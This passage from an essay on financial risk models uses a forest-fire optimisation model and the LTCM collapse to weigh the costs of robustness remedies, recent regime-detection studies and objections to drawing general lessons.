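| 11 and 11 | 45 hectares | 45 hectares |

The optimised forest burns 40 percent less than the evenly divided one under expected conditions, but three times as much if sparks start to land evenly. It has fewer firebreaks in the south, so the rare southern fire is ten times the size of a northern one. Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness in their model. When sparks landed evenly on a forest designed for concentrated sparks, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree planted in a firebreak could also let a fire through, while a small change in a random forest made little difference.

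The middle row is an example of what they call backing off from the peak yield. The owner gives up three hectares in expected conditions and more than halves the loss if the sparks move.

Like the forest, LTCM protected itself almost completely against the most common danger it faced, which for a bond trader is a general rise in interest rates. That protection made it seem safe to borrow 25 times its capital. The fund came through 1994 well, then failed when the price gaps between similar assets widened. The comparison isn't exact, since the partners also prepared for some rare disasters.

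Carlson and Doyle wanted the model to explain power laws, in which very large events are much more common than a bell curve would allow. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a generalised version of the model produces a power law only because Carlson and Doyle assumed three others. This is a serious objection to their account of disaster statistics, but the forest calculation above doesn't depend on a power law, only on a limited budget and a designer who spends it where trouble is most likely. Carlson and Doyle say that the model does not realistically represent any particular system, so it cannot show how fragile a given fund or power grid is.

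### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in ordinary years | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wider estimates of risk | Lower return, in proportion to the cut in positions | The margin is too small |
| Worst-case optimisation | Low for a narrow range of cases, high for a wide one | Something happens outside the range |
| Regime-switching models | Trading costs and false alarms | The regime is new or arrives too quickly |
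| Reserves | Idle money earns only interest | Managers spend the reserve too early |
| Smaller commitments | Lower return, in proportion to the cut | The shock exceeds what the smaller size can absorb |
| Limits on shared methods | Some firms use a worse method | Firms reach the same positions independently |

A fund that doubles all its volatility estimates has to halve its positions to stay within the same risk limit. Halving positions would have reduced LTCM's 1995 return before fees from 59 to about 32 percent if the spare capital had earned 5 percent. Widening every estimate by the same factor also leaves the mix of trades unchanged, so the fund still holds too much of whatever looked safest in the sample. Cutting positions directly reduces returns by the same amount and does not require anyone to pretend that the estimates are better than they are.

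In worst-case optimisation, the designer lists the conditions that seem possible and picks the plan whose worst result across them is least bad. If the forest owner believes that anything could happen, the best plan is 11 blocks in each half, which raises the expected loss in normal conditions by two-thirds. If the southern share of sparks can be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, the best plan is about 16 blocks in the north and 6 in the south, and the normal loss rises by only a sixth. Choosing the range is difficult. LTCM's stress tests covered several disasters, but apparently not one in which nearly all its trades lost heavily together.

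A fund that keeps cash in reserve gives up the difference between what its trades earn and the interest on cash. If that difference is 25 percentage points, keeping 36 percent of capital in cash, the share LTCM gave back to investors at the end of 1997, lowers the yearly return by nine points. In return, the fund can survive a shock that nobody has thought of. It can also use the cash to add to its trades when prices are best, but if it does so too early, it has nothing left if prices fall further.

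These remedies address feedback only if many users adopt them. One approach is to update models more slowly. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of work on performative prediction, researchers have proposed penalizing large changes between refits. This makes refitting steadier, but the resulting model may still be bad.

Regulators could also discourage firms from all using the same method. If ten banks use the best available model, and it fails in 5 percent of years, all ten fail together one year in twenty. If they use ten different models that each fail in 6 percent of years, independently of one another, the average number of failures rises from 0.5 to 0.6 a year, but the chance that at least half of them fail in the same year drops to about 0.015 percent. Real models would be much less independent, because they are fitted to the same history. The merger traders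 Beunza and Stark studied did their own research and still overlooked the same risk.

### Detecting a new regime in time

Regime detection seems to offer protection without the permanent cost, since a fund could take full positions in calm markets and cut them when conditions change. The usual tool is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own average returns and volatility, and estimates the probability of each state from the latest data.

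Allain and Kogelbauer (2026), in *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation*, report one of the more favourable recent tests. Their model uses twelve economic and market indicators to classify each month as crisis, inflation, expansion or fragile. They gave it fourteen historical months as labelled examples to keep the meaning of each state stable. Each month from 1990 to April 2026, they fitted the model to earlier data and moved money towards shares in an expansion, commodities in an inflation, and US government bonds in the other two states.

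| Strategy, 1990–2026 | Yearly growth | Largest fall from a peak | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime model | 9.2% | 17% | 1.19 |
| Equal parts shares, bonds and commodities | 7.0% | 33% | 0.91 |
| American shares only | 11.1% | 51% | 0.79 |

The model reduced the worst loss by two-thirds compared with shares, but over 36 years a dollar in the regime strategy grew to about $24, while a dollar in shares grew to about $45. The result also depended heavily on how the states were labelled. A different labelling method, used with the same type of model and the same trading rule, had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.83, lower than that of an equally weighted portfolio.

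Allain and Kogelbauer chose the fourteen example months with hindsight, although the model could use each one only after a year's delay. Thirteen fell within the test period, and the model initially gave seven of those the same label the researchers later chose, including all four crisis months. It labelled the three inflation months of 2022 as crisis, which moved money towards government bonds while rising interest rates were pushing bond prices down. At that point, its only example of inflation was from September 1974. The model had trouble with a condition nearly missing from its sample, which is the problem regime detection is supposed to solve.

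Most other recent results are less encouraging. In *Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?*, Sarkar (2026) wrote down his hypotheses before opening the data for 2023–25. From 2016 to 2022, buying shares that had just fallen had worked best in stressed markets, but this relationship did not reappear in the new data. A rule that traded only in apparently favourable regimes still raised the Sharpe ratio of a five-day strategy from 0.34 to 0.62, but Sarkar could not attribute the gain to the relationship he had found earlier.

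*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) found that information from a hidden Markov model barely changed the accuracy of a share-ranking model. A rule that stopped trading when the VIX was high gave false alarms in three profitable periods. However, one simple on-off rule in the same study had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 on the final test data, compared with −0.34 for adjusting positions gradually.

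Other tests show practical problems with detecting regimes. In *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026), the detected regime changed 26 times in 56 months, so a fund following it would have had to rearrange its portfolio about every two months. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports that its hidden Markov models fitted much worse during the Covid crash and the later rise in interest rates, when a warning would have been most useful.

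In *When the Rules Change*, Kang (2026) tested a regime strategy on Korean shares. With its settings frozen at the end of 2022, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of −1.65 in 2023–24. This is weak evidence against regime detection, because the same trading signal also lost money without it over the full sample. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) cites older studies in which portfolios that allowed for regime shifts outperformed those that ignored them. It adds that many early studies estimated their regimes on fixed samples or seldom updated them, so their results are less informative about recognising a new regime in time.

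False alarms are hard to avoid because crises are rare. Suppose 5 percent of months are crises, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the other months. It will raise an alarm in 13.5 percent of months, and only about 30 percent of those alarms will be real. Detection can also come too late for a fund like LTCM. A model that updates at the end of each month would have flagged August 1998 after the fund had lost 44 percent of its capital, when it could no longer sell much of what it owned. Regime detection therefore better suits an investor with little debt and easily traded assets, who can tolerate reacting a month late.

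*Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) argues that detecting the current regime adds errors, and favours choosing a model that works acceptably across several past regimes. Such a model doesn't depend on recognising the regime in time, but it protects only against conditions similar to those in the data.

### Objections to drawing a general lesson

People remember LTCM because it failed spectacularly. Other funds may have used equally short samples and as much debt, then closed quietly with a profit. Picking the most dramatic failure out of thousands of funds is much like picking the best of thousands of backtests, since both make an extreme result look typical. Readers can therefore learn from the case how a fitted strategy fails, but almost nothing about how often this happens. The later losses add only a little evidence about frequency, because they were also chosen as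 failures.

Hindsight also makes it easy to choose a lesson. LTCM would have lost less in 1998 if it had studied older data, borrowed less, avoided popular trades or found more patient lenders. If the fund had survived, the critics who draw these lessons might have praised its discipline in holding on. A fairer test is to write down what a lesson predicts before looking at the next case, as Sarkar did with his hypotheses. By that standard, the later record of JWM Partners is better evidence for borrowing less than for using more data.

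The objection that robustness gives up return in most years is correct, and whether the price is worth paying depends on the odds. In the forest, moving from 20 and 2 blocks to 17 and 5 costs 2.9 hectares in a year when sparks land as expected and saves 72.8 in a year when they land evenly. It pays on average if the chance of an even year is above

2.9 / (2.9 + 72.8) ≈ 3.8 percent

or about one year in 26. An owner with many forests in different places can go by that average. One with a single forest and a large loan should accept the extra cost at much lower odds, because a fire that destroys a quarter of the trees may also bring in the lender.
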